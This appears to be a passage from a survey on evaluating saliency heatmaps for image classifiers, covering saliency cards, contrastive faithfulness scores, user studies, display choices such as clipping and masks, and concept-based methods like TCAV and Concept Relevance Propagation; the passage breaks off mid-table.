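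Müller still recommends measuring performance, but on tasks that people can do better if they know where something is. There is decent evidence that such tasks can separate good heatmaps from bad ones. In older research on visual inspection, for example of X-rayed luggage, correctly placed highlights consistently improved performance. In an experiment on quality control with simulated explanations, misplaced highlights made people do worse than they did with no explanation. But the results of such tasks apply only to uses in which people are searching for something.

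Kim and colleagues argue that people exaggerate the cost of studies with human participants, which is the usual practical objection to them. For their Grad-CAM distinction study, they paid 50 participants $12 an hour for around seven minutes each, a total of $70. They think the main obstacles are the time and skill needed to design a study and build its interface, and they released HIVE's code for others to reuse.

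This is a good answer for studies with crowd workers, but we learn least about expert use from them. Specialists' time is expensive, and many will not take part. Sümer and colleagues invited 124 geneticists to look at 18 photographs, and 28 completed the survey.

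## Assessing each heatmap for a stated question

In the studies Müller reviewed, whether heatmaps helped people depended on the task, and no single task could represent the others. Some researchers conclude that, instead of seeking a universal score, evaluators should first state what someone wants to learn from a heatmap, then test whether it is good enough for that purpose.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that the field had no universally agreed definition of an explanation, and argued that explanations have to address the right questions if people are to work well with a machine. Experiments by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), suggest why the question matters. Heatmaps made with LRP helped participants learn some of the image features the network was sensitive to,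 but seemed to give them very little help in predicting its output for new images.

Heatmaps are even less suited to some other questions. In an experiment reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowd workers saw heatmaps for images with captions and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they reported high confidence about equally often whether they were right or wrong. To answer, they had to add up the colours over two areas of different sizes, which is probably hard to do by eye.

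### What a saliency card records

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, turned this view into a way of documenting attribution methods. They object to calling evaluations "sanity checks" or "axioms", because such names imply that an ideal method would pass them all. Every heatmap leaves out most of what the network does, so a method's designer must choose what to keep. Boggust and colleagues doubt that one set of choices will suit every user.

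A saliency card describes one attribution method by ten attributes, which they drew from 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations:

| Attribute | What the card records |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Whether the method produces the same heatmap every time |
| Hyperparameter dependence | How much the heatmap depends on settings that the user chooses |
| Model agnosticism | How much access to the model the method needs |
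| Computational efficiency | How long a heatmap takes to compute |
| Semantic directness | How simple it is to say what the values mean |
| Input sensitivity | Whether the heatmap reflects how the model responds to changes in the image |
| Label sensitivity | Whether the heatmap changes with the class it explains |
| Model sensitivity | Whether the heatmap changes when the model changes meaningfully |
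| Minimality | How few unnecessary pixels the heatmap highlights |
| Perceptual correspondence | Whether the picture gives a correct impression of the values |

The card describes how the method works for the first five attributes and summarises published tests for the others. Deletion, insertion and ROAR come under input sensitivity, and tests that scramble the model's weights come under model sensitivity, so the card has no single entry for faithfulness. Overlap with human annotations comes under perceptual correspondence, but Boggust and colleagues would use it only where the model is known to rely on the region people marked. Under this restriction, map A would not get a low score for showing the snow.

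A card's entry on hyperparameters could prevent a mistake. Integrated Gradients usually starts from a blank black image. A black pixel in an X-ray matches that image, so it gets no importance, even if the network relies on it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of black pixels that indicate a bone fracture. A hospital's software supplier would learn from the card to choose another starting image or another method.

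Suppose a researcher has to choose between Grad-CAM and LIME. In Boggust and colleagues' timings on one graphics processor, Grad-CAM took about 0.01 seconds per image and LIME about 10 seconds. At those speeds, 100,000 heatmaps would take roughly 17 minutes with Grad-CAM and 12 days with LIME. Grad-CAM also produces the same heatmap every time, while LIME's results can vary because it uses randomly altered copies of the image. A researcher who wants statistics for a whole dataset would therefore choose Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer and access to the gradients, so a biologist who can only upload data to someone else's model through a website would have to use LIME or a similar method.

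These choices are easy because one method is impossible to use or far too slow. A card is less helpful when both methods are practical and the user needs to know which gives the better heatmap for a particular classifier. Its test results come from other models and images, and Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can change from one image to the next. One person Boggust and colleagues interviewed wanted scores computed for their own use, and several discussed generating cards from a user's own model and data.

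### What the interviews found

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people for 30 to 60 minutes each, including machine learning researchers, developers of attribution methods, a computational biologist, a consultant and a radiologist. Eight had used heatmaps before, and all eight had chosen methods that were popular in earlier work because of that popularity. Two also mentioned ease of implementation. With the cards, participants ranked the attributes for their own task and picked a method within a few minutes.

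Their priorities often conflicted. The biologist wanted minimal heatmaps, because colleagues would otherwise have to check hundreds of highlighted amino acids. A developer of attribution methods wanted the opposite, since a minimal heatmap might leave out a feature the model had wrongly learned to use. The radiologist was used to noisy images and considered minimality unimportant, although researchers often assume that laypeople need clean heatmaps. The radiologist did insist on getting the same heatmap every time, because a small change in the highlighted area could affect a diagnosis.

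Boggust and colleagues take these conflicts as evidence that no method is ideal for everyone. But the participants' ratings also show some agreement. None of the eight experienced users considered label sensitivity unimportant, so a method that produces the same heatmap for every class would have suited almost none of them. Six also called model sensitivity essential.

The interviews do not show that the cards led to better choices. Nobody measured how well the chosen methods worked, there was no group without cards, and four of the nine participants came from the researchers' own professional network. The biologist also doubted one of the tests on the cards, which involves scrambling a layer of the neural network. If the layer is redundant, scrambling it may make no real difference, and an unchanged heatmap would be correct.

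### Why husky, why not shih-tzu, and why dog

A saliency card helps a user choose a method, but the same method can produce heatmaps for different questions. Elisha and colleagues classify these questions in their Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy. The reference frame is what the explanation compares the class with. "Why husky?" involves no comparison, so they call it pointwise. "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" calls for a contrastive explanation of why the model chose one class rather than another. Granularity is how broad the category is. "Why dog?" is also pointwise, but it concerns a group of classes.

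Most attribution methods can be adapted to all three questions by changing the quantity they explain. Grad-CAM normally uses the gradient of one class score. For the contrastive question, Elisha and colleagues use the gradient of the husky score minus the shih-tzu score. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the heatmap becomes

$$M = \sum_k \big(\alpha_k^{\text{husky}} - \alpha_k^{\text{shih-tzu}}\big)A^k,$$

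where $A^k$ is a feature map and $\alpha_k$ its weight for each class, as in ordinary Grad-CAM. They leave out the ReLU, since negative values now mark evidence for the shih-tzu. For "Why dog?", they add up the scores of all the dog breeds.

Suppose a new classifier has learned from photographs in which both breeds often stood in snow. It gives the husky photograph a probability of 0.6 for "husky" and 0.4 for "shih-tzu", and each region contributes as follows:

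| Region | Husky | Shih-tzu | Husky minus shih-tzu | Both breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ears | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fur | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A correct heatmap for "Why husky?" shows the snow brightest, then the ears, then the fur. For "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", only the ears should be bright. For "Why dog?", the snow should be three times as bright as the ears or the fur. All three heatmaps are faithful to the same classifier, but someone who saw the second without its question might conclude that the classifier ignores the snow, which supplies half of the husky probability. Elisha and colleagues argue that showing heatmaps without a stated question makes this kind of misreading more likely.

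### Four scores for different questions

Deletion follows the probability of one class as pixels disappear, so it cannot test whether a heatmap distinguishes two classes. Elisha and colleagues propose four scores that track other probabilities during the same kind of removal. Let $x_\alpha$ be the image $x$ after the evaluator has blacked out the fraction $\alpha$ of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and let $f_c$ be the probability of class $c$. For a heatmap that explains why the model prefers class $B$ to class $A$, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score is

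$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big],$$

where AUC is the area under the curve as $\alpha$ rises from 10% to 90%. Removing the evidence for $B$ should help $A$ catch up, so a higher score is better.

In the example, $B$ is the husky and $A$ is the shih-tzu. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the three regions as equal in area and remove them one at a time until nothing is left. The contrastive heatmap puts the ears first, and since it gives the snow and the fur the same value, let the snow go next. The heatmap for "Why husky?" puts the snow first, then the ears. The difference $f_A - f_B$ changes like this:

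| Regions removed | Ears first | Snow first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| One | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Two | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

With the ears first, the average heights of the three steps are −0.1, 0 and 0, so the area is −0.03. With the snow first, they are −0.2, −0.1 and 0, so the area is −0.10. The contrastive heatmap therefore does better on this score. On deletion for "husky" alone, where lower is better, it does worse, with 0.27 against 0.23. Each heatmap does better on the score that fits its question.

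The other three scores are easier to compare if $d_c = f_c(x) - f_c(x_\alpha)$ stands for the drop in the probability of class $c$, and $\bar d_G$ for the average drop over a group $G$:

$$\mathrm{CGC} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\tfrac12(d_A - \bar d_{G})\big], \quad \mathrm{PGS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\bar d_{G}\big], \quad \mathrm{CGS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\tfrac12(\bar d_{G} - \bar d_{H})\big].$$

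Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) is for questions like "Why husky and not another dog?", with $A$ as the husky and $G$ as the other breeds. A good heatmap marks pixels whose removal lowers the husky's probability and raises the other breeds' probabilities. The Pointwise Group Score (PGS) is for "Why dog?", and a heatmap scores well if removing the pixels it marks lowers the average probability of the dog breeds. The Contrastive Group Score (CGS) is for "Why dog and not cat?", with $H$ as the group of cats.

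The published definition of CCS leaves some doubt about which question the experiments tested. Elisha and colleagues let $A$ be the model's top class and $B$ the runner-up from the same group. Taken literally, this means that when a model answered "husky" and the runner-up was "shih-tzu", they scored the heatmap for "Why shih-tzu and not husky?" All their CCS values are positive, which fits this reading, since the top class would usually stay ahead as the evidence for the runner-up disappears.

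### What changed in the rankings

Elisha and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base, and two sizes of vision transformer on photographs from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. They ran five methods on the convolutional networks and five on the transformers. They count these as ten methods, but Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, is in both sets.

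They report deletion scores only for the convolutional networks, so only there can the old ranking be compared with the new:

| Rank | Deletion | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IIA | IIA |
| 2 | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| 3 | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
| 4 | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
| 5 | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |

Each ranking is the same for both networks on all three datasets. The deletion and CCS rankings put the same method first and differ only in the order of two pairs of adjacent methods. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM were close on both scores. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, for example, Score-CAM did better on deletion (14.59 against 14.73, where lower is better), and Grad-CAM did better on CCS (22.64 against 22.10, where higher is better).

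The four new scores rank the methods almost identically. Four networks, three datasets and four scores give 48 rankings, and within each type of network these are identical except for one swap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. This casts doubt on the claim that different questions need different evaluations, because a researcher who only wants to know which method to use would have reached nearly the same answer with any one of the scores.

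The result does not contradict the point about heatmaps, because Elisha and colleagues adapted every method to each question before scoring it. Grad-CAM's contrastive heatmap may look very different from its ordinary one even if Grad-CAM ranks second both times. A more direct test would score the same method's ordinary and contrastive heatmaps on CCS, as in the worked example. The paper's tables do not include this comparison, so they do not show how much a user loses by looking at a heatmap made for the wrong question.

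Three of the four researchers had earlier helped to develop IIA, which comes first on all the new scores, and this is a further reason for caution. Another is how they treat CDROP, an older contrastive score on which IIA comes third. They take this ranking as a sign that CDROP may be flawed, because IIA's heatmaps look focused and contrastive, but that uses the method to judge the metric. CDROP does have a weakness that they describe independently of IIA's ranking, since it builds on a calculation that can penalise a good heatmap if the rival class had a low probability from the start.

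They also conclude from the higher values of PGS and CGS that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The scores can't show this because the four formulas have different ranges. In the husky example, the best possible CCS is −0.03 and the best possible PGS is 0.32, although both come from perfect heatmaps of the same classifier. The scores can still rank methods on the same question.

The common worry that deletion-style scores depend on the choice of fill seems less serious here, because Elisha and colleagues repeated the tests with other fills, including blur and noise, and report the same trends.

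### Whether contrastive heatmaps help people

The four scores in Elisha and colleagues' framework measure faithfulness, and an evaluator can calculate all of them without showing a heatmap to anyone. In the version of their paper published in March 2026, they present the framework as a step towards explanations "meaningfully aligned with human understanding", but they report no experiment with people and leave measures of usefulness for specific tasks to future work.

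Elisha and colleagues base the link to human understanding on an argument from social science, citing a 2019 review by Miller for the claim that people naturally explain by contrast, so that "Why husky?" often means "Why husky and not some other dog?" This is a good reason to let users state the alternative they have in mind, but it does not show that they will understand the resulting heatmap, which they have to read as a difference between two classes.

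The prompt-guessing study by Bilgiç and colleagues offers some indirect support. Their correction also makes a heatmap relative to alternatives, and it improved people's guesses. But they calculated it differently, and telling two objects in a photograph apart is much easier than understanding why a network preferred one breed to another.

Contrastive heatmaps are also likely to be of limited help, because they still show only where the network found its evidence. Müller blamed this limitation for many failures of ordinary heatmaps. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a user of a bird identification app said of a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Other users complained that knowing which parts mattered did not help them get better identifications in future.

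An experiment could test the link fairly directly. Participants would see either the ordinary or the contrastive heatmap, with its question printed above, and predict which region to cover so that the classifier no longer prefers "husky" to "shih-tzu". In the example, the correct region is the ears. If people who saw the contrastive heatmap did no better than those who saw the ordinary one, its higher CCS would be of little practical value to them.

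### A shared procedure instead of a shared score

The main objection to question-specific tests is that they leave no common standard. If one paper reports CCS and another reports PGS, readers can't tell which method is better, and a researcher could choose the question that most favors a new method. The users Boggust and colleagues interviewed already had trouble comparing methods that had been evaluated with different tests.

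Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, take the opposite approach. They collected human judgements of explanations and used them to build the PASTA-score, an automated score that predicts what people will prefer. This single number allows comparisons even between different forms of explanation. But it measures only which explanation people like better, not which one helps them.

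The reply to the objection is that researchers could share a procedure even if their tests and pass marks differ. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose one for medical devices. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, although their paper is research and not a rule for manufacturers. Each explanation method gets a card that names its audience, its task, the model it explains and its known failures. Evaluators then check four things in a fixed order:

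1. Consistency: whether the heatmap stays similar after small changes to the image.
2. Plausibility: whether it matches what experts marked.
3. Fidelity: whether it reflects what the model used.
4. Usefulness: whether clinicians do the task better or faster with it.

Only methods that pass the first three checks go on to the fourth, which saves clinicians' time. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks, but want developers to justify the marks they use for each application.

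Lago and colleagues tried the procedure on Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, two methods related to Grad-CAM, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image altered the heatmaps noticeably even when the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on plausibility and fidelity. They did not test usefulness, the one check that involves clinicians.

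The order of the checks is also a problem. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of a scan. A heatmap that shows this reliance is faithful but implausible, and their procedure could reject it at the second step, before anyone checks its fidelity. Map A could fail in the same way. The order makes some sense for a clinician using an approved device, but it would be bad for a developer looking for faults.

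A survey suggests which parts of a procedure could be the same for everyone. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5 for several uses. The experts rated completeness 4.37 for auditing a model but 3.11 for supporting a decision. Faithfulness stayed between 4.09 and 4.61 for every use, and both groups rated it highest overall. These ratings are opinions about imagined decision-support systems, not results with heatmaps, but they suggest that some qualities matter whatever the use.

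A workable procedure might therefore fix the steps and the faithfulness check, and choose the rest to suit the heatmap's use. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator would write down who will use the heatmap, what they want to know and what result would be good enough. For a developer worried about backgrounds, the question is "Why husky?" The evaluator would run deletion on that classifier with more than one fill, then test whether developers find the fault more often with the heatmap than without. For a developer who wants to know why the classifier confuses two breeds, the question is contrastive, so the evaluator would use CCS and test whether developers can predict what would change the answer.

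Such a procedure would allow comparisons between studies of the same question, provided they also used similar models and baselines, but it would not produce one ranking of all attribution methods. Researchers would find it harder to choose a favorable test afterwards, though they could still choose an easy question at the start.

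## Changing how heatmaps are displayed

An attribution method only produces numbers. Someone then has to decide how bright the largest number should look, which numbers to leave out and how much of the photograph to cover. Two research groups could therefore ask the same question about the same classifier, use the same attribution method and still show their participants different pictures. Some researchers think these display choices cause part of the trouble with heatmaps.

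*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons a person may misunderstand a heatmap: the model reasons differently from people, the attribution method misrepresents the model, or the picture misrepresents the attribution values. Deletion scores and randomisation tests can expose a poor attribution method, but evaluators usually calculate them from the values rather than the picture, so these tests miss errors in how the values are displayed.

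### How numbers become a picture

A heatmap often starts with more than one number per pixel. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) describes an attribution with separate values for the red, green and blue parts of each pixel. A programmer has to combine the three to draw one colour per pixel. If one pixel has the values 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and another has 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, adding them gives 0.2 and 0.4, so the second pixel looks more important. Dropping the minus signs before adding gives 1.0 and 0.4, so the first pixel looks more important.

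Sundararajan and colleagues say that ignoring the signs of attributions is dangerous because heatmaps from two very different networks may then look alike. Integrated Gradients, for instance, did worse on the randomisation test when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs.

The program then scales the values to a range that the screen can show, often by dividing them all by the largest, which makes every heatmap equally bright at its brightest point. If the largest value is 0.6 in one photograph and 0.06 in another, both appear at full brightness, and a viewer cannot tell that the evidence in the second was much weaker.

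Clipping narrows the range of values that the colours cover. Zhao and colleagues describe it with two cut-offs, $p_0$ and $p_1$. A pixel whose scaled value is $t$ appears with the brightness

$$d(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le p_0 \\ \dfrac{t-p_0}{p_1-p_0} & \text{if } p_0 < t \le p_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } t > p_1. \end{cases}$$

If the two cut-offs are equal, the result is a mask, in which each pixel is either on or off. The table shows how two pixels with similar values would look under different settings:

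| Display | Pixel with value 0.45 | Pixel with value 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale, from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Clipped to the range 0.4–0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | invisible | invisible |

The two pixels look almost the same on the full scale. Clipping makes the second three times as bright as the first, and the threshold removes both.

Some papers clip heatmap values heavily. The appendix to *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) gives a recipe for making heatmaps look better by setting the lowest 80% of values to the bottom of the scale and the highest 1% to the top, so only the remaining 19% of pixels can show differences in importance.

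Clipping can also hide how much more the husky classifier relies on the snow than on the ears. Map A gives the snow 0.6 and the ears 0.3. With an upper cut-off of 0.3, both appear at full brightness. With a threshold of 0.5, only the snow remains visible. A deletion test that uses the original values gives map A a score of 0.33 in both cases.

A colour scale then turns brightness into colour. Sundararajan and colleagues would like a feature with twice the attribution to look twice as bright, but they concede that this is hard because people do not perceive brightness in proportion to pixel values. Zhao and colleagues used a scale that runs from dark red to bright yellow, so that higher values always look lighter.

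Last, the program combines the colours with the photograph. A coloured layer can cover the details that a viewer wants to check. Unofficial Google Data Science instead uses the attributions as a soft window, so that the important parts of the photograph show through. If a program does this by multiplying the attribution by the image, an important region that is dark in the photograph will stay dark in the heatmap.

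### Masks, contours and continuous colour

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the display affects people's judgement when the attribution values stay the same. They compared masks, contours and ordinary heatmaps with a continuous colour scale. Each contour line joins pixels of equal importance, like the height lines on a hiking map. Participants judged whether a heatmap matched an object in the photograph.

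They made Grad-CAM heatmaps for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For each photograph they explained the network's five most likely classes, so many heatmaps concerned something other than the outlined object. They then selected heatmaps that matched the object imperfectly, because they expected the display to matter little when a heatmap clearly fits or misses. A third of these overshot the object, covering most of it and a lot of background. Another third undershot it, covering only a small part, and the rest overlapped it partially.

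Ninety people took part, 49 recruited through the website Prolific and 41 college students. Each person saw only one type of display, with 30 people per type, and completed 60 trials. In each trial, participants saw one photograph with nine versions of the same heatmap, drawn with different cut-offs, and selected all the versions that captured the object. The number selected, from 0 to 9, measured approval. Zhao and colleagues had first tried showing one version at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended on the order of the versions.

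Approval rose with IoU, the overlap between heatmap and object, but at different rates:

| Display | Increase in approved versions per unit of IoU |
|---|---|
| Contours | 8.53 |
| Continuous heatmap | 7.96 |
| Mask | 4.36 |

When IoU was 0.1 higher, people approved about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with continuous heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and continuous heatmaps was not significant, though people found contours more mentally demanding. The type of display had no significant effect by itself, probably because people rejected poorly matching heatmaps however they were displayed.

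One photograph of a polar bear suggests why masks did worse. The heatmap was bright on the upper and lower body and dim at the waist. One participant saw it in continuous colour and approved six versions, apparently accepting the dim waist. Another saw masks that cut the bear in two and approved only three.

People tolerated heatmaps that overshot the object more than those that undershot it, approving 3.59 versions on average compared with 2.41. Their tolerance of overshooting also depended on the display, as they approved 4.24 versions with contours, 3.90 with continuous colour and 2.63 with masks. They could presumably treat the dimmer surroundings as less important, which a mask doesn't allow.

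People were less likely to approve overshooting heatmaps when the values were scattered over the image in a complicated pattern. Zhao and colleagues expected the spread of values to matter more for some displays than others, but found no significant difference. People approved more versions when the object had a more complex outline.

Zhao and colleagues also found that, for masks and contours, people preferred higher cut-offs when a heatmap overshot the object, since these shrink the visible area, and lower ones when it undershot. With continuous colour, the lower cut-off mattered most. The usual full range, from 0 to 1, led to responses similar to those for other ranges centred on 0.5. No single cut-off was best for every heatmap, so Zhao and colleagues built a prototype in which a designer moves a slider and sees how people would probably respond to each setting.

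The slopes need careful interpretation because they combine nine settings rather than describing one well-chosen display. A mask with a threshold of 0.9 leaves only a few bright spots, while most ranges of continuous colour still show the general shape. Masks may therefore have done worse partly because more of their settings were bad. The study also covered only Grad-CAM, and it measured how well people thought a heatmap matched an object, which is weak evidence of whether they understood the network.

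### Metrics that ignore the display

Zhao and colleagues conclude that automatic overlap scores are not enough to evaluate explanations, because people's responses varied considerably even among heatmaps with nearly the same IoU. Evaluators usually compute IoU from a mask, but viewers normally see continuous colour. Approval rose almost twice as fast for continuous colour as for masks.

IoU can also give the same score to a heatmap that covers too much and one that covers too little. If an object covers 100 pixels, a heatmap that covers the object and another 100 pixels of background has an IoU of 100/200, or 0.5. A heatmap that covers only half the object has an IoU of 50/100, which is also 0.5. In the study, people were more likely to approve of the first heatmap. Zhao and colleagues suggest using their statistical model of human judgement instead of automatic overlap scores, which would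 predict plausibility better, but not faithfulness.

Faithfulness scores do not need to predict what people see, so it's reasonable to calculate them from the original values. But a researcher who uses such a score as evidence that a heatmap will inform its viewers may be relying on values the viewers never see. For example, if the program clips everything below the 80th percentile, it hides most of the values the evaluator tested.

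LIME usually appears as a cut-out and Grad-CAM as a soft blob, so a user study that compares them in their usual forms changes both the method and the display, and either could explain a difference in the results. Differences in display could also hide a real difference between methods, which might be one reason why the choice of method mattered little in many user studies.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) controls for how much of the image is revealed in a study of four attribution methods on photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. Participants saw a heatmap with a masked copy of the image. Because people can recognise an object more easily when they see more of it, a constraint ensured that none of the competing methods gained by revealing a larger portion. But this also means that the test no longer shows each method as its users would normally see it.

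### Four principles for drawing a heatmap

Sundararajan and colleagues propose four principles for displaying attributions. Graphical integrity means brightness should match the size of the values. Coverage means a large share of the important features should be visible. Morphological clarity means the highlighted features should have clear shapes without much noise. Layer separation means a viewer should be able to see both the attributions and the original image.

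Graphical integrity and coverage conflict because a few pixels often have much higher values than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a photograph of a fireboat and its water jets. When they scaled the Integrated Gradients values in the obvious way, only about 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, showing 80% of the total attribution would require about 150,000 of a million pixels to be visible.

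The arithmetic explains why so much disappears. Screens commonly show brightness in steps from 0 to 255. If the upper cut-off is $c$, a pixel with attribution $a$ appears at

$$b = 255 \cdot \frac{\min(a, c)}{c}.$$

To see 75% of the attribution in the fireboat image, a viewer needs to see pixels with as little as 1/25 of the largest value. Without clipping, $c$ is the largest value, and these pixels have a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduces $c$ to about a fifth of the largest value, so the same pixels have a brightness of about 50 and become visible. However, clipping also makes the top 1% of pixels look equally bright, although some have five times the attribution of others.

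To make shapes clearer, Sundararajan and colleagues use two standard image-processing operations, one that fills small holes in the highlighted areas and one that removes isolated specks. They can then group the remaining pixels into connected regions, keep the regions with the most attribution, and draw only their outlines. The outlines also help with layer separation because they leave the photograph visible. But a network might rely on a texture that looks like noise, and the clean-up would remove it from the heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend making the clean-up a separate setting.

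Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend printing the class and its score on the picture. Negative values are harder to handle because they often lie beside positive ones along the same edge, where they only add clutter, but sometimes they show that a whole feature counts against the class. The researchers suggest first showing experts both positive and negative values, then leaving out the negative ones if they turn out to be mostly redundant.

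Five ophthalmologists compared the displays on retinal photographs, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease that diabetes can cause. They first made their own diagnosis, then saw two displays of the same attribution values side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment. Two of the five judged each image.

On 87 images, the doctors preferred the plain display to the clipped one by about two to one. They complained that the plain display missed important features and that the clipped one highlighted irrelevant ones. The irrelevant highlights seem to have bothered them more. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that they probably clipped too much. On another 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped display, again by about two to one. When they didn't prefer the outlines, they usually said that the outlines missed something important.

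Clipping improved coverage but lost the comparison, and nobody compared outlines with the plain display. The experiment measured preference, although Sundararajan and colleagues say they would ideally have measured how accurately doctors diagnose with each display.

Doctors may also consider a detail irrelevant when a developer needs to know about it. In one retinal image, the clipped display highlighted a notch unrelated to the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that certain cameras leave this notch, and that one of these cameras took a large share of the photographs of some stages of the disease. A display tuned to doctors' preferences might remove the highlight, but a developer would want to see it because it may mean the network has learned to recognise the camera.

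### Where but not what

Changing a heatmap's colours or cut-offs cannot add information that the attribution values lack. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces for which a network estimated different ages. All three heatmaps highlight the eyes. According to the paper's analysis, the network recognised large irises and round eyes in the child, more visible eyebrows and whites of the eyes in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles in the oldest person. The heatmaps show that the eyes mattered, but viewers have to guess what the network recognised there.

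Heatmaps for birds have the same problem. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe. It doesn't show whether the network used their colour, shape or both. Achtibat and colleagues add that heatmaps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

The experiment with captioned images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* shows how hard it can be to tell from heatmaps what a network relied on. Its 50 crowd workers correctly judged whether a network had used the picture or the caption 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The training images showed zebras, cabs or cucumbers, each with a word written at the bottom. For some networks the word always named the object. For others, a fixed share of the words, up to 100%, were random. To find out what a network used, the researchers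 tested it on images without captions, and if it remained accurate, it had relied on the picture.

Each worker was assigned one network, trained with either correct or entirely random captions, and completed six tasks covering the three classes and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four images with their heatmaps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10.

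In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference in importance between the picture and the caption or chose the wrong one as more important. For cabs, the network trained with correct captions relied mainly on the picture, but people thought the caption mattered more. When one attribution method conveyed the right answer, the other always failed, so a user with only one of them couldn't have known whether to believe it. The experiment can't show whether the heatmaps were wrong or people misread them, because nobody tested the heatmaps' faithfulness separately.

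The same paper proposes a way to measure a concept directly, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test stripes, a user collects images of striped things and random images, and records how a layer of the network responds to each. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of responses, and the vector $v$ at right angles to its boundary points towards "striped". The sensitivity of the zebra score $h$ to stripes in an image is then

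$$S = \nabla h \cdot v,$$

which is positive if moving the layer's response towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive $S$. If 80 out of 100 qualify, it is 0.8.

TCAV scores closely matched the results of testing the networks without captions. But the crowd workers judged only heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have understood TCAV scores better. TCAV scores also identify a concept but not its location in a photograph, while heatmaps have the opposite problem.

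### One heatmap for each concept

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, tries to show both the location and the concept. It builds on LRP. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, its input $i$ in the layer below receives a share proportional to what it contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$. In ordinary LRP, $m_j$ is always 1. In CRP, the user selects one or more channels of a layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern, and $m_j$ is 0 for the other channels in that layer. The resulting heatmap shows only the relevance that passed through the selected channels.

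In map A, the ears contribute 0.3 of the husky score. If 0.2 of that passed through a channel for pointed shapes and 0.1 through a channel for dark fur, the two CRP heatmaps would both highlight the ears, with totals of 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to the ears' 0.3 in the original heatmap, but a viewer could now see that shape mattered more than colour.

The viewer still has to work out what each channel responds to. CRP therefore shows image patches for which the channel was most relevant to a prediction. If all the patches show fur, a person can label the channel "fur". Achtibat and colleagues admit that such labels are subjective, and some channels may respond to things people have no word for.

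This approach explained an odd result for the ImageNet class "safe". An ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of an image. CRP traced the relevance to channels that respond to white strokes in written characters, which revealed that the network was using a watermark. One of those channels was also relevant to "mop", "screw" and other classes whose photographs had similar watermarks. But the network used the same channel to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it could have damaged legitimate predictions.

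Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP against four kinds of ordinary heatmap, with 25 crowd workers for each method. They trained two networks, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. The results for three of the methods were:

| Method | Said yes when the border mattered | Said yes when it did not | Difference (percentage points) |
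|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 27.4% | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 27.5 |
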